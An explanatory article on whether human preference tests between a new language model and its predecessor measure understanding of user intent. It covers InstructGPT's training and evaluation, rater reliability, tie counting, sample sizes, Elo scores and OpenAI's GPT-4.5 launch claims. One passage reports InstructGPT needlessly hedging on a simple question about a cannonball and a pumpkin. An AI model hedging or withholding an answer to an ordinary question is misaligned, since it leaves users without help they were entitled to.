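# Human preference tests against earlier models as a measure of how well AI understands user intent

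## User intent and the idea of measuring it by preference

A head-to-head preference test compares two language models by showing a person, called a rater, both models' answers to the same request and asking which is better. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer its answer. Developers often run such tests between a new model and its predecessor and offer the result as evidence that the new model understands users better. OpenAI did so in February 2025, when it reported how often testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o. But a win rate measures preference, and how far it supports a claim about understanding depends partly on what there is to understand in a request.

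### What a user wants from a request

User intent is what the person who wrote a request wants from it, including what they left unsaid. It covers the instruction, the unstated constraints and the purpose. Suppose a tenant types, "Write a short email to my landlord saying that the heating is broken." That sentence is the instruction. The unstated constraints are that the email should be polite, should not contain an invented date for the breakdown, and should be ready to send, without a page of advice on tenancy law underneath. The purpose is to get the heating repaired. An email could follow the instruction exactly and still serve the purpose badly, for instance if it didn't include a question about when somebody will come.

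*Position: Natural Language Should Not Fully Replace Formal Languages* (2026) formalizes the first part of this split by representing a task as a triple (C_exp, C_imp, M), where C_exp is the set of constraints the text specifies, C_imp is the set of implicit constraints the user intends, and M is the space of possible outputs. Two emails to the landlord can both satisfy C_exp and differ only in how much of C_imp they satisfy. This is probably the main difference between two capable models' answers to the same simple request.

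The triple doesn't list the user's purpose separately, but *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, does. It distinguishes a user's immediate desires, which a model should read "neither too literally nor too liberally", from final goals and from background desiderata, which are standards the user might not mention even if asked. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so a single word would be too literal a reading. Someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want new content. When a user asks for one bug to be fixed, the final goal is code that works as a whole, and an unstated standard is that the fix should stay in the same programming language.

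The same words can also carry different intents. In a published specification of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) describes two people who request code with no further guidance, one wanting a detailed explanation and the other wanting code to run. Intent also depends on circumstances. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a user at a medical appointment who asks an assistant to turn on Do Not Disturb but may well still want emergency contacts to get through. Silencing the phone completely would follow the literal request but fail to do what the user meant.

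*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) defines understanding without reference to preference. Under its definition, a model understands the user's intent if it gives the same distribution of responses to prompts that express the same intent, and different distributions to prompts that express different intents. If the tenant had written "need to tell landlord heating's dead, keep it brief", a model that understood would produce much the same range of emails as it did for the original prompt. A preference test instead records how raters react to answers, so using it to measure understanding requires an argument that those reactions reflect the model's understanding.

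### From a preference to a claim about understanding

The argument runs through four statements, each of which can be true while the next is false:

1. A rater prefers answer A to answer B.
2. The rater does so because A fits the request better.
3. The rater's view of what fits matches what the user wanted.
4. The model that wrote A will do as well on other requests.

Preference tests may not even measure preference, because raters who are asked to choose an answer will choose one whether or not they have an opinion. For example, a rater who must choose between two nearly identical emails to the landlord will still pick one. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of behavioural research to make this point. In some cases, survey respondents who answered the same political question months apart gave close to random answers,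 which suggests that they had no stable view. People also form preferences as they answer, influenced by the wording of the question or the order of the options. In an experiment on harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters and found that the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Harm is contested, so this figure shouldn't be applied to judgements of which email is better. They accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality rest on stable preferences. The doubt is greatest when the two answers are close, as those from a new model and its predecessor may often be.

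A real preference may have little to do with how well an answer fits the user's intent. The rater may like one email for its warmer tone or greater length, or may have spotted a factual mistake in the other. A mistake is a good reason to reject an answer, but it does not show that the model misread the request. Raters told to pick the more "helpful" answer may also interpret that word differently, one as informative, another as emotionally supportive, and a third as actionable. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeating the question does not reveal this problem, because each rater may consistently apply a different meaning.

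The rater and the user may also be different people. An outside rater, who did not write the request, has only its words to go on. If the tenant has already phoned the landlord twice and got no reply, the right email is a firm one, but an outside rater who doesn't know about the calls will reasonably prefer the friendly version. A first-person rater, who wrote the request, does not have to guess what it meant. Even then, the tenant judges the email before sending it, and will only learn whether it works when the landlord responds or fails to.

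The last statement concerns generalisation. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) treats the underlying quantity as the probability that a randomly sampled rater prefers one model's answer to the other's, for prompts drawn from a fixed distribution and under a given protocol. That probability may change if the mix of prompts changes, so winning on emails does not show that a model would win on legal drafting. A win is also relative to the other answer, so an email can win even when both miss the point.

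### The same judgement in training and in testing

Preference tests of this kind arose in connection with how developers train their models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people prefer, or that a model of their choices predicts they would prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tied this method to user intent. The OpenAI team started from GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next piece of text on web pages, a different objective from doing what a user asks.

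Their method had three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. It gives each answer a score r, and the scores translate into choices by the formula

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

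If the two answers have equal scores, the rater is equally likely to pick either one, and if A scores one point higher, there is about a 73% chance that the rater picks A. In the third step, which produced InstructGPT, the language model answered new prompts and an algorithm adjusted it to raise its answers' scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of the first step.

Developers use human preferences both to train a model and to test it because nobody has a formula for "what this user wanted" that a computer could apply to a landlord email. Using them twice is legitimate. If the aim was to produce answers that people prefer, the obvious check is whether people do prefer them.

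A preference test cannot detect faults that the raters share. Ouyang and colleagues describe a likely example. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict accurately. The researchers suspected this was partly because they had told their raters to reward epistemic humility, which led the raters to favour hedged answers and the reward model to learn that preference. Raters with the same preference at test time would count such hedging in the model's favour, even though the person asking presumably wanted to hear that the pumpkin would explode.

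### The InstructGPT study

Much of the later work followed the design of this evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test that partly measured agreement with the researchers' own rankings. The prompts came mainly from customers who had used earlier versions of InstructGPT through OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out models. For testing, the researchers kept only prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They asked the raters to do their best to infer the intent of whoever wrote the prompt, and to skip it if the task was very unclear. The written instructions listed "Answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it" as one mark of a helpful answer.

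Inferring intent was an explicit part of the raters' job, but not all of it. During training, raters put helpfulness first. In the final evaluations, they had to give truthfulness and harmlessness more weight for most tasks, and a more helpful answer could win only under certain conditions, such as being much more helpful and only slightly less truthful. For borderline cases, the instructions told raters to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it has raters consider what they would want instead of what the user wanted.

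Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 ± 3% of comparisons. GPT-3 was at a disadvantage because it had never been trained to follow instructions, so the researchers also tested a "few-shot" version, with a prefix designed to put it into an instruction-following mode. Two of them each spent an hour looking for good prefixes, and they used the best one. Raters still preferred InstructGPT 71 ± 4% of the time. A well-chosen prefix therefore made up a fair part of GPT-3's deficit without any change to the model. Raters also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

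The raters also scored each answer from 1 to 7 and filled in a set of yes-or-no labels, which show more about what a win consisted of than the win rate alone. One label recorded whether the answer failed to follow the correct instruction or task, another whether it satisfied a constraint in the instruction (such as a limit of two paragraphs), and another whether it made things up. InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on all of these. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the input, such as summaries, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The first two labels directly measure whether a model did what the request asked for. The third is a less certain sign of understanding, because although users generally want an answer without made-up facts, whether or not they say so, a model can interpret a request correctly and still get the facts wrong.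 Raters who saw all these improvements would have combined them into a single preference, so the 85% win rate does not show how much each contributed. Other labels covered general standards that a user need not spell out, such as whether an answer was inappropriate for a customer assistant or gave harmful advice. No label specifically covered the purpose behind a request or the unstated wishes of a particular user, such as the tenant's wish for an email that is ready to send.

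An example in the paper shows how wide the gap could be. A prompt in French asked for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 returned three more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Ouyang and colleagues say they picked the prompt to illustrate the behaviour, so it doesn't show how often this happened. But when only one model attempts the task, almost any rater could easily infer from a preference for that model that it better understood the request. Such easy cases are rare in later comparisons, where both models have had this kind of training.

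The training raters, whose choices had shaped the model, agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A separate group of held-out raters, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training raters did. This is good evidence that the model had not merely learned the tastes of 40 particular people. It is weaker evidence that the raters understood what users meant, because two outsiders who see the same few words may well make the same wrong guess.

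Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty. They note that their raters did not write the prompts, so what a user intended could differ from what a rater inferred from the prompt alone. Raters also could not see the context in which anyone would use the answer. They often had little to read, because half of the test prompts were no longer than 49 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Raters marked the intent as unclear for 7.9% of the test prompts, but that figure leaves out any prompts they misread with confidence. The study could not find those because nobody went back to ask the customers. Most comparisons also had only one rater because of cost.

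### The case for asking people

The inference from preference to understanding can fail in many ways, but testing models only on questions with known answers would leave out much of what people ask for. Raters labelled about 57% of the prompts in the InstructGPT data as open-ended generation or brainstorming, and about 18% as classification or question answering, the tasks that are easiest to mark automatically. The landlord email, for example, has no single correct answer. It could be written well in many ways and badly in many more, and a marking scheme drawn up in advance would have to anticipate all the unstated constraints.

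Ouyang and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of standard language tasks. Raters preferred InstructGPT to these models in 78 ± 4% and 79 ± 4% of comparisons, respectively. The researchers explain the result partly by the collections being narrow, since they consist of tasks that are easy to score. The result should be discounted somewhat because the raters were the people whose preferences InstructGPT had learned to satisfy. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it applies to tests as much as to training, since a model can do well on every task that has an answer key and still be poor at most of what its users want.

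Another advantage of people is that they can recognise a failure they would not have thought to describe. The tenant might well forget to include politeness in a list of requirements, but would reject a rude email at once, as would most strangers.

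## How a head-to-head test is built and what a win rate says

A tester comparing two models has to decide which requests to use, how to run the models, what to show the raters and how to count their choices. Each decision can move the win rate by several points, and some leads that developers report are no bigger than that. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) gives three win rates for GPT-4.5 over GPT-4o, and the two highest are 63.2% and 57.0%.

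### Requests and model settings

Requests from real users resemble what a model will receive after release, but a few heavy users can dominate the sample. Ouyang and colleagues therefore limited the InstructGPT data to 200 prompts per user. A tester can also write requests for the test, but then the tester's idea of a typical request shapes the result.

How requests are selected matters as much as where they come from. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared pairs of answers to requests from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both answers in a pair, one with access to notes about the participant's life and preferences and one without. The researchers kept 15 requests from each pool of 100, choosing those where a language model judged that the notes had made the most substantial difference. This selection gave participants a difference to judge, but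 the results describe only requests where memory mattered, which may be a minority. Selecting requests this way to test a new model against its predecessor would inflate the new model's lead. Suppose the two models give equivalent answers to half of all requests, so raters split evenly on those, and raters prefer the new model 64% of the time on the other half. The new model's win rate would be 57% on all requests, but 64% if the test kept only those where the answers differ.

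Fixed sets of prompts tend to give steadier results than prompts that users write themselves. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* compared the same pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, and on MT-Bench, a curated set of prompts, and found that the variance in win rates from prompt to prompt was about 1.5 times as high on the Arena. The paper also concludes that curated prompts produce wider margins between models. This is less convincing, because in its own figures the median margin over an even split was 28.5 percentage points on MT-Bench and 32.1 on the Arena.

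A model's answers also depend on settings such as the degree of randomness, the tools it can use and the hidden instructions that a developer places before the user's request. The memory study tested two sets of instructions on the same underlying models. When the instructions were to use the model's notes only if this would meaningfully improve the answer, participants preferred the answer with memories in 43.3% of comparisons and the one without in 40.6%. When the instructions encouraged the model to bring in personal context wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. Counting ties as half a win, the win rate for memory fell from about 51% to about 43%. If a developer spends months refining the instructions for a new model but runs its predecessor with whatever instructions it had before, the win rate partly reflects the work on the instructions.

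### What raters see and what they have to decide

In a blind test, raters do not know which model wrote which answer. A rater who knew which answer came from the new model might expect it to be better and read it more charitably. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tested a method for making models act on stated values. Its raters saw a spreadsheet with two answers labelled A and B, in an order randomised for each comparison. A separate key recorded which system had written each answer, and the researchers used it only after the raters had finished. Blinding cannot disguise a familiar style, though, so somebody who uses the predecessor every day may still recognise it.

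Random order guards against raters favouring an answer because of its position. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that the answer read last may have made a stronger impression. If position explains the whole difference, a model that always appeared second would win about 53% of the decided comparisons against an equally good rival, which is nearly half of the way from 50% to 57%. Randomising the order doesn't remove this bias, but it lets both models benefit from it equally often.

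The question put to raters determines what their choices mean. Raters asked "Which answer is better?" can weigh accuracy, tone, length and anything else they notice. Raters in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* were asked a much narrower question: which answer better demonstrated a given set of values. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) had reviewers judge constraint following separately from overall creative quality, so a beautifully written story that ignored part of the brief could win on quality and lose on constraint following. To support a claim about user intent, a developer could similarly ask which answer comes closer to what the writer of the request wanted. The result would then concern user intent, although few raters could keep that judgement entirely apart from their general liking for an answer.

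When raters answer several questions, the order may matter too. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of speech synthesis systems in Indian languages, required an overall choice first and locked it before raters saw six more detailed questions. The aim was to record an immediate judgement and prevent raters from rationalising it afterwards. Wang and colleagues instead had raters score each answer on qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity before choosing between the two. A rater who has just scored an email for verbosity probably has its length in mind when choosing.

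Wang and colleagues also didn't let raters call two answers equal. Unless both answers were too poor to judge, raters had to say that one was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers wanted to discourage raters from avoiding a choice and make them look harder at small differences, and this had some success. Raters still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs they had scored as equally helpful. But some pairs that would have been ties probably produced disagreement instead, because the raters' choices averaged roughly zero in 22% of samples.

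Raters often declare a tie when they have the option. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, analysed three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena and found that 30–40% were draws. The gap between two models' ratings was almost unrelated to the chance of a draw. The request mattered more. Draws were 37% more likely on requests that a language model had labelled as the very easiest and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. Two models of quite different ability can both name the capital of France, so a tie on a question like that is poor evidence that they understand users equally well.

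Most of these tests cover a single request and a single answer, which may penalise a model for asking a useful question. If the tenant asks for an email about the broken heating and one model asks how long it has been broken, there is nothing to send yet, and a rater may prefer the other model, which guessed. Testing longer conversations is closer to ordinary use, and there the question might lead to the better email. However, the two conversations diverge as soon as the rater replies, so the rater ends up comparing answers to different messages.

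### The choice of raters

Raters disagree partly because they want different things. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, treat the preference on each request as a split within a population, which might be 50/50 on a contentious request and 80/20 on a clearer one. They argue that disagreement is often systematic, because people define a problem differently or weigh the same criteria differently. A win rate therefore depends on who the raters are as well as on which models are compared. For example, the three annotators in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) came from the project's own organisation. The paper claims only a quick check, and they may be fine for that, but three colleagues are unlikely to represent the public.

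Testers usually also discard some judgements as unreliable, and their method affects which judgements remain. One method is to include pairs of identical answers, as in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where raters scored how similar two answers were and gave identical pairs the maximum score in 46 of 48 checks. This catches people who aren't reading without penalising unusual tastes. Discarding judgements because they differ from the rest is riskier. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It rose from 0.489 for the raw choices to 0.843 after they kept only the three most similar choices for each task and dropped tasks where those three were still far apart. This is sensible for training data, because they wanted a clear signal, but in a test of how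 well a model serves users, the discarded judgements may come from users it serves badly.

### The predecessor as a baseline

Comparing a new model with its predecessor tells existing customers whether they are likely to prefer the new one. But the predecessor can be an awkward baseline, partly because it has usually influenced the requests used in the test. People learn how to phrase things for the model they have, and stop asking for things it can't do. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from users of earlier InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they ran a second comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The results did not change significantly, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. In a typical product launch, the requests come from users of the predecessor, so the bias would favor the predecessor. The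 test may then understate the improvement, because it would contain few of the requests that people had given up on.

The predecessor may also not be one fixed model, because a developer can update a model it hosts online without changing the name. Wang and colleagues identify one of the models in their results by a dated version, GPT-4o-2024-08-06. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4.5 refers to the earlier model only as GPT-4o, so people outside the company can't tell from it which version lost or repeat the comparison against that version.

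Beating a weak baseline is easy and shows little. A new model could match InstructGPT's 85% win rate over plain GPT-3 and still be mediocre. For their main chart, Ouyang and colleagues chose a middling baseline, a version of GPT-3 trained only to imitate contractors' answers. A middling baseline leaves room for win rates to rise for better models and fall for worse ones.

### From votes to a win rate

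Suppose raters make n comparisons, and the new model has W wins, L losses and D ties. With each tie counted as half a win, its win rate is

w = (W + D/2) / n.

If a new model wins 400 of 1,000 comparisons, loses 300 and ties 300, its win rate depends on how ties are counted. The rate is 55% if each tie counts as half a win, and 57.1% (400/700) if ties are left out, as in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*. If the win rate is the share of all comparisons in which raters preferred the new model, it is 40%, even though the model won more often than it lost. OpenAI defines its measure as the percentage of queries where testers preferred GPT-4.5, and doesn't mention ties.

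Counting each tie as half a win also makes the win rate depend on how many easy requests the test includes. If the tester adds 1,000 questions that both models answer perfectly, and raters call every one a tie, the win rate falls from 55% to 52.5% even though neither model has changed. The rate without ties stays at 57.1%, but it doesn't show how rarely the choice of model made a difference. Reporting wins, losses and ties separately avoids the problem.

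The standard error measures how much the win rate would typically vary if the tester drew another sample of the same size. For independent comparisons it is

SE = √[((W + D/4)/n − w²) / n],

which reduces to √[w(1 − w)/n] when there are no ties. A win rate of 57% from 400 comparisons without ties has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval runs from roughly 52% to 62%.

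A related calculation gives the number of comparisons a tester needs in the first place. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* uses the standard approximation

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / (4δ²),

where δ is the distance of the true win rate from 50%. The value z₁ is 1.96 if the tester accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference between two equal models. The value z₂ depends on the power, meaning the chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and is 0.84 for 80% power. For a true win rate of 57%, this gives (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4 × 0.07²), or about 400 comparisons. Since δ is squared, halving the lead quadruples the number.

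| True win rate without ties | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 | about 6,600 |
| 55% | about 785 | about 1,050 |
| 57% | about 400 | about 540 |
| 60% | about 195 | about 260 |
| 63.2% | about 115 | about 150 |

Small tests can therefore miss real differences. The check in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* used 150 pairs and, as the paper acknowledges, was not designed for statistical power. With 150 independent comparisons, a test has at least an 80% chance of detecting a lead only if the true win rate is about 61% or higher. If such a test finds no significant difference, the models may be equal or the test may have been too small.

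These calculations assume that comparisons are independent, but they are often correlated. A ranking of nine answers to one prompt yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues found these so strongly correlated that treating them as separate data points harmed the training of their reward model. Judgements by the same person can also be correlated. If each rater makes m judgements, and any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the win rate is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten raters making 40 judgements each and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 2.95, so 400 comparisons give about as much information as 136 independent ones. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found almost no such inflation from repeated prompts on Chatbot Arena, where few prompts recur, but this result does not carry over to a small paid panel.

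### Different patterns behind the same 57%

A win rate of 57% could mean that the new model is slightly better on every request, with 57% of people preferring its answer each time. It could also mean that everyone prefers the new model on 14% of requests and people split evenly on the other 86%, since 14% plus half of 86% is 57%. This second pattern would fit a model that had learned to handle one kind of request its predecessor always misread. The same win rate could also come from a model that is clearly better than its predecessor on 32% of requests, clearly worse on 18%, and about equal on the remaining half.

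Distinguishing these patterns requires several raters per request, because with only one, all three can produce the same overall win rate no matter how much data is collected. Two randomly chosen raters would agree 51% of the time under the first pattern, 57% under the second and 75% under the third. InstructGPT's raters agreed about 73% of the time, which suggests that decisive differences on individual requests are common. However, the models they compared probably differed more than most new models do from their predecessors.

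The patterns also produce different win rates when votes are combined. Suppose five people judge each request and the tester records only the majority verdict. With a slight edge on every request, the win rate rises from 57% to 63%, because taking a majority magnifies a small lead. With 14% decisive wins, it stays at 57%. A reader who isn't told whether a percentage counts individual votes or majority verdicts could easily mistake one for the other.

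If a tester knew which requests made up the decisive 14%, six comparisons on them would almost settle the question, because six verdicts would all agree by luck only about 3% of the time. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* analyses a two-stage version of this idea, in which the tester uses a few judgements to find the types of request on which the models differ, then uses most of the rest on those types. This works when the difference is concentrated in certain types. The paper proves that when the difference is spread thinly across all types, no method of allocating judgements does substantially better than sampling in proportion. Most of the comparisons it examined were of this second kind.

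### Raters who change their minds

The same person may choose differently on another day, which the calculations so far have ignored. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested this by having ten participants return after three days and judge the same pairs of answers again, without seeing their earlier choices. The researchers counted how often a participant preferred the same answer both times, whether slightly or strongly.

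| First judgement | Same answer preferred after three days | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These participants had written the requests themselves, so guessing at what somebody else wanted cannot explain why they changed their minds. The researchers had also selected pairs with substantial differences, and choices between a typical pair of answers from a new model and its predecessor might well be less stable. Some of the failures may not have been reversals, because participants could also say the second time that the answers were about the same.

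But the study is small. The gap between the two categories is 15 percentage points with a standard error of about 11, which doesn't account for all the judgements coming from only ten people. Strong preferences are very likely more stable than weak ones, but the exact rates could be quite different in a larger sample. The researchers acted on this result by using only "much better" judgements when they tested their model of participants' preferences.

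Other studies have found raters more consistent. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, raters saw 10% of the pairs again in reverse order and gave the same verdict over 90% of the time on average. Some of those answers were gibberish or contained made-up facts, which would make choosing easier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, raters repeated their ratings after a substantial delay, and no rating changed by more than one point out of five. But those raters were judging similarity, where personal taste matters less.

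Random inconsistency moves a win rate closer to 50%. If each rater has a settled preference but reports the wrong one with probability e, two reports of the same preference match with probability (1 − e)² + e², so a match rate of 68% implies an error rate of 20%. Errors at that rate shrink the win rate's distance from 50% to 60% of its true size, so a reported 57% would correspond to a true preference of nearly 62%. This model is simplified and ignores ties, but it shows that purely random errors cannot produce a lead where there is none. Errors that most raters share, such as a preference for confident prose, can produce one.

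### Bradley-Terry scores and Elo points

When there are more than two models, testers often convert win rates into a single score per model using the Bradley-Terry model. The formula is the one behind InstructGPT's reward model, with a strength for each model in place of a score for each answer. Public leaderboards usually show the strengths on the scale of the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players. On that scale, a model that leads another by d points has a win rate of

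p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

and solving for the lead gives d = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)). A win rate of 57.0% equals about 49 Elo points, and 63.2% equals about 94. With only two models, this restates the win rate and adds no information. The scores also have no absolute meaning, because adding 100 points to every model leaves all the predictions unchanged.

A middling baseline is useful because two very different models can have almost the same win rate against a weak one. On this scale, going from a 95% to a 97% win rate takes about 92 points, nearly as many as going from 50% to 63.2%.

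The original Elo method updates the scores after every contest, so the result depends on the order of the votes. That suits chess players, whose skill changes, better than a model that stays the same. *am-ELO* (2025) notes that testers commonly deal with this instability by shuffling the votes many times and recalculating the scores. Testers can instead fit the Bradley-Terry strengths to all the votes at once, which makes the order irrelevant. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* did this, then refitted the strengths to 500 random resamples of the votes to get a 95% interval for each system, and ranked one system above another only if their intervals did not overlap. *FigmaEval* (2026), a benchmark for design work, uses software to sort designs without asking reviewers about every pair, and warns that win rates from actual votes are not interchangeable with those from the completed rankings.

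Bradley-Terry scores also allow predictions about pairs of models that nobody has compared. If a new model beats its predecessor 57% of the time (a difference of 49 points), and the predecessor beat the model before it 63.2% of the time (94 points), the newest should score 143 points above the oldest, which implies a win rate of about 69%. A developer with a series of such wins could present them as steady progress. But the prediction assumes that each model has a single strength that applies against every opponent, which may not be true of people's preferences.

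### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose three raters rank models A, B and C from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the group's preferences are circular even though each rater's are consistent. No set of Bradley-Terry strengths can reproduce this, since A would have to be stronger than B, B stronger than C, and C stronger than A.

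A single person's preferences can also be circular. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that this happens when different attributes decide different comparisons. A rater might prefer landlord email A to B for its tone, B to C for its length, and C to A because C asks for a repair date. The paper also reports a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal groups of raters with different tastes; a tester would need rankings of three or more answers to identify them.

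It is less clear how often circles occur in practice. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows mathematically that group preferences have a real chance of forming a circle even with three answers, and that under its assumptions this chance approaches certainty as the number of answers grows. Real raters may have more similar tastes than the paper assumes. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found circles in judgements of long answers in 4.7% to 15.3% of the cases it could test, but the judges were language models, so the rates may not apply to people.

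Preferences among successive models would form a circle if raters preferred each new release to the one before but still preferred the oldest to the newest. This could happen if, for example, each release became warmer but slightly less accurate, and raters noticed the lost accuracy only once it had added up. Each release would still win against its immediate predecessor. A developer could rule out such a circle by occasionally comparing the newest model directly with a much older one.

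## Developers' tests of a new model against its predecessor

When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, part of its case for the model was a preference test against GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that testers preferred GPT-4.5 on 63.2% of professional requests, 57.0% of everyday requests and 56.8% of creative ones. These leads are modest. A user who tried five everyday requests on both models, with a 57% chance of preferring GPT-4.5 each time, would still have a 37% chance of preferring GPT-4o on most of them.

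*GPT 4.5 Released*, a blog post by Helicone, which sells software for monitoring AI models, gives different figures for the same test without citing a source: 70.8% for professional requests, 58.4% for creative ones and 56.9% for everyday ones. These probably don't come from an earlier version of OpenAI's chart, because Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, described win rates of between 56.8% and 63.2% on the day of the launch, so OpenAI's own figures are the ones to use.

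### What OpenAI disclosed about the test

OpenAI defines its measure as the "percentage of queries" on which testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o. It doesn't say who the testers were, how many comparisons they made, what question they were asked, where the queries came from, whether the test was blind, or how it counted ties.

Developers often publish a system card with a new model, mainly to report safety tests. OpenAI's (2025) 31-page card for GPT-4.5 does not fill the gaps, because it reports no preference test. The closest it comes is a remark that internal testers found the model "warm, intuitive, and natural". These testers are presumably OpenAI staff, and it is unclear whether they also produced the win rates.

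OpenAI doesn't say who wrote the requests, which is probably the most serious omission for a claim about user intent. Its "testers" could be people who rated responses to their own requests and knew what they wanted, or outside raters who had to guess. The question the testers answered matters almost as much.

Without a sample size, the differences between categories are hard to interpret. The 6.2-point gap between professional and everyday requests would not be statistically significant with fewer than about 480 comparisons in each category. The gap between everyday and creative requests is small enough to ignore.

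The treatment of ties could change the result a great deal. If OpenAI's testers called 30% of everyday comparisons a tie, a rate similar to Chatbot Arena's, the reported 57.0% could correspond to quite different results, depending on how OpenAI did the counting:

| Possible method | GPT-4.5 preferred | Tie | GPT-4o preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers had to choose, so there were no ties | 57% | 0% | 43% |
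| Ties left out of the calculation | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Each tie counted as half a win | 42% | 30% | 28% |
| Preferences for GPT-4.5 as a share of all requests | 57% | 30% | 13% |

The last row is closest to the literal wording of OpenAI's definition. It would also be a much stronger result than the others, with GPT-4.5 winning more than four times as often as it lost, so the omission may not make OpenAI's result look better. The phrase "percentage of queries" also suggests one verdict per query. If several testers judged each query, OpenAI must have combined their votes, and a majority rule can turn a small lead in votes into a larger lead in queries won.

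### From preference to "EQ"

In the same announcement, OpenAI said that GPT-4.5 was better at following user intent, had greater "EQ" (emotional intelligence), and had "a better understanding of what humans mean". The chart of win rates comes just after a paragraph on teaching models about human needs and intent, and just before the last of those claims. OpenAI never states that the win rates measure understanding of intent, but readers will naturally take them as the evidence for it because the announcement includes no other figures on it.

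Press coverage linked the tests to EQ more closely than OpenAI had. In the Fortune article *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, Kahn (2025) wrote that, according to OpenAI's post, testers had judged the model to have more "EQ" than earlier ones. OpenAI said early testing showed that conversations with GPT-4.5 felt more natural, but the claim of greater EQ was its own. The only judgment it reported from testers in the comparison was which answer they preferred. Helicone called the evaluations "extensive", although OpenAI had not indicated their size.

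The results by category don't fit the claims especially well either. The new model's largest lead was on professional requests, where broader knowledge is likely to help most. If the main improvements were in emotional intelligence and creativity, the largest leads should probably have been on everyday and creative requests. But people's tastes in creative writing vary, which would keep the win rate near 50% even for a better writer, and professional requests may contain more unstated constraints for a model to pick up. Even so, there is no particular reason in these figures to credit the gains to better understanding rather than broader knowledge.

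### OpenAI's example conversations

OpenAI illustrated the claim about EQ with a user who writes, "I'm going through a tough time after failing a test". GPT-4.5's reply, about 50 words long, offers sympathy, reassurance that one failed test is no reflection on the user's abilities, and a choice between talking about what happened and being distracted. The contrasting answer, presumably from GPT-4o, is about 260 words long. It has a line of sympathy followed by six numbered suggestions, from working out what went wrong to drawing up a study plan.

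The message contains no instruction, so a model has to infer what the user wants from very little. Many people who write something like this probably want sympathy before advice, and for them GPT-4.5 gives the better answer. Its answer also relies on fewer assumptions. The longer answer recommends asking a teacher or professor about extra credit, which wouldn't help someone who failed a driving test. But GPT-4.5 offers only conversation or distraction, and a student who has to resit the exam soon might well prefer the longer answer's study plan. OpenAI doesn't say whether a real user wrote the message, and without a user to ask, nobody can determine which answer was wanted.

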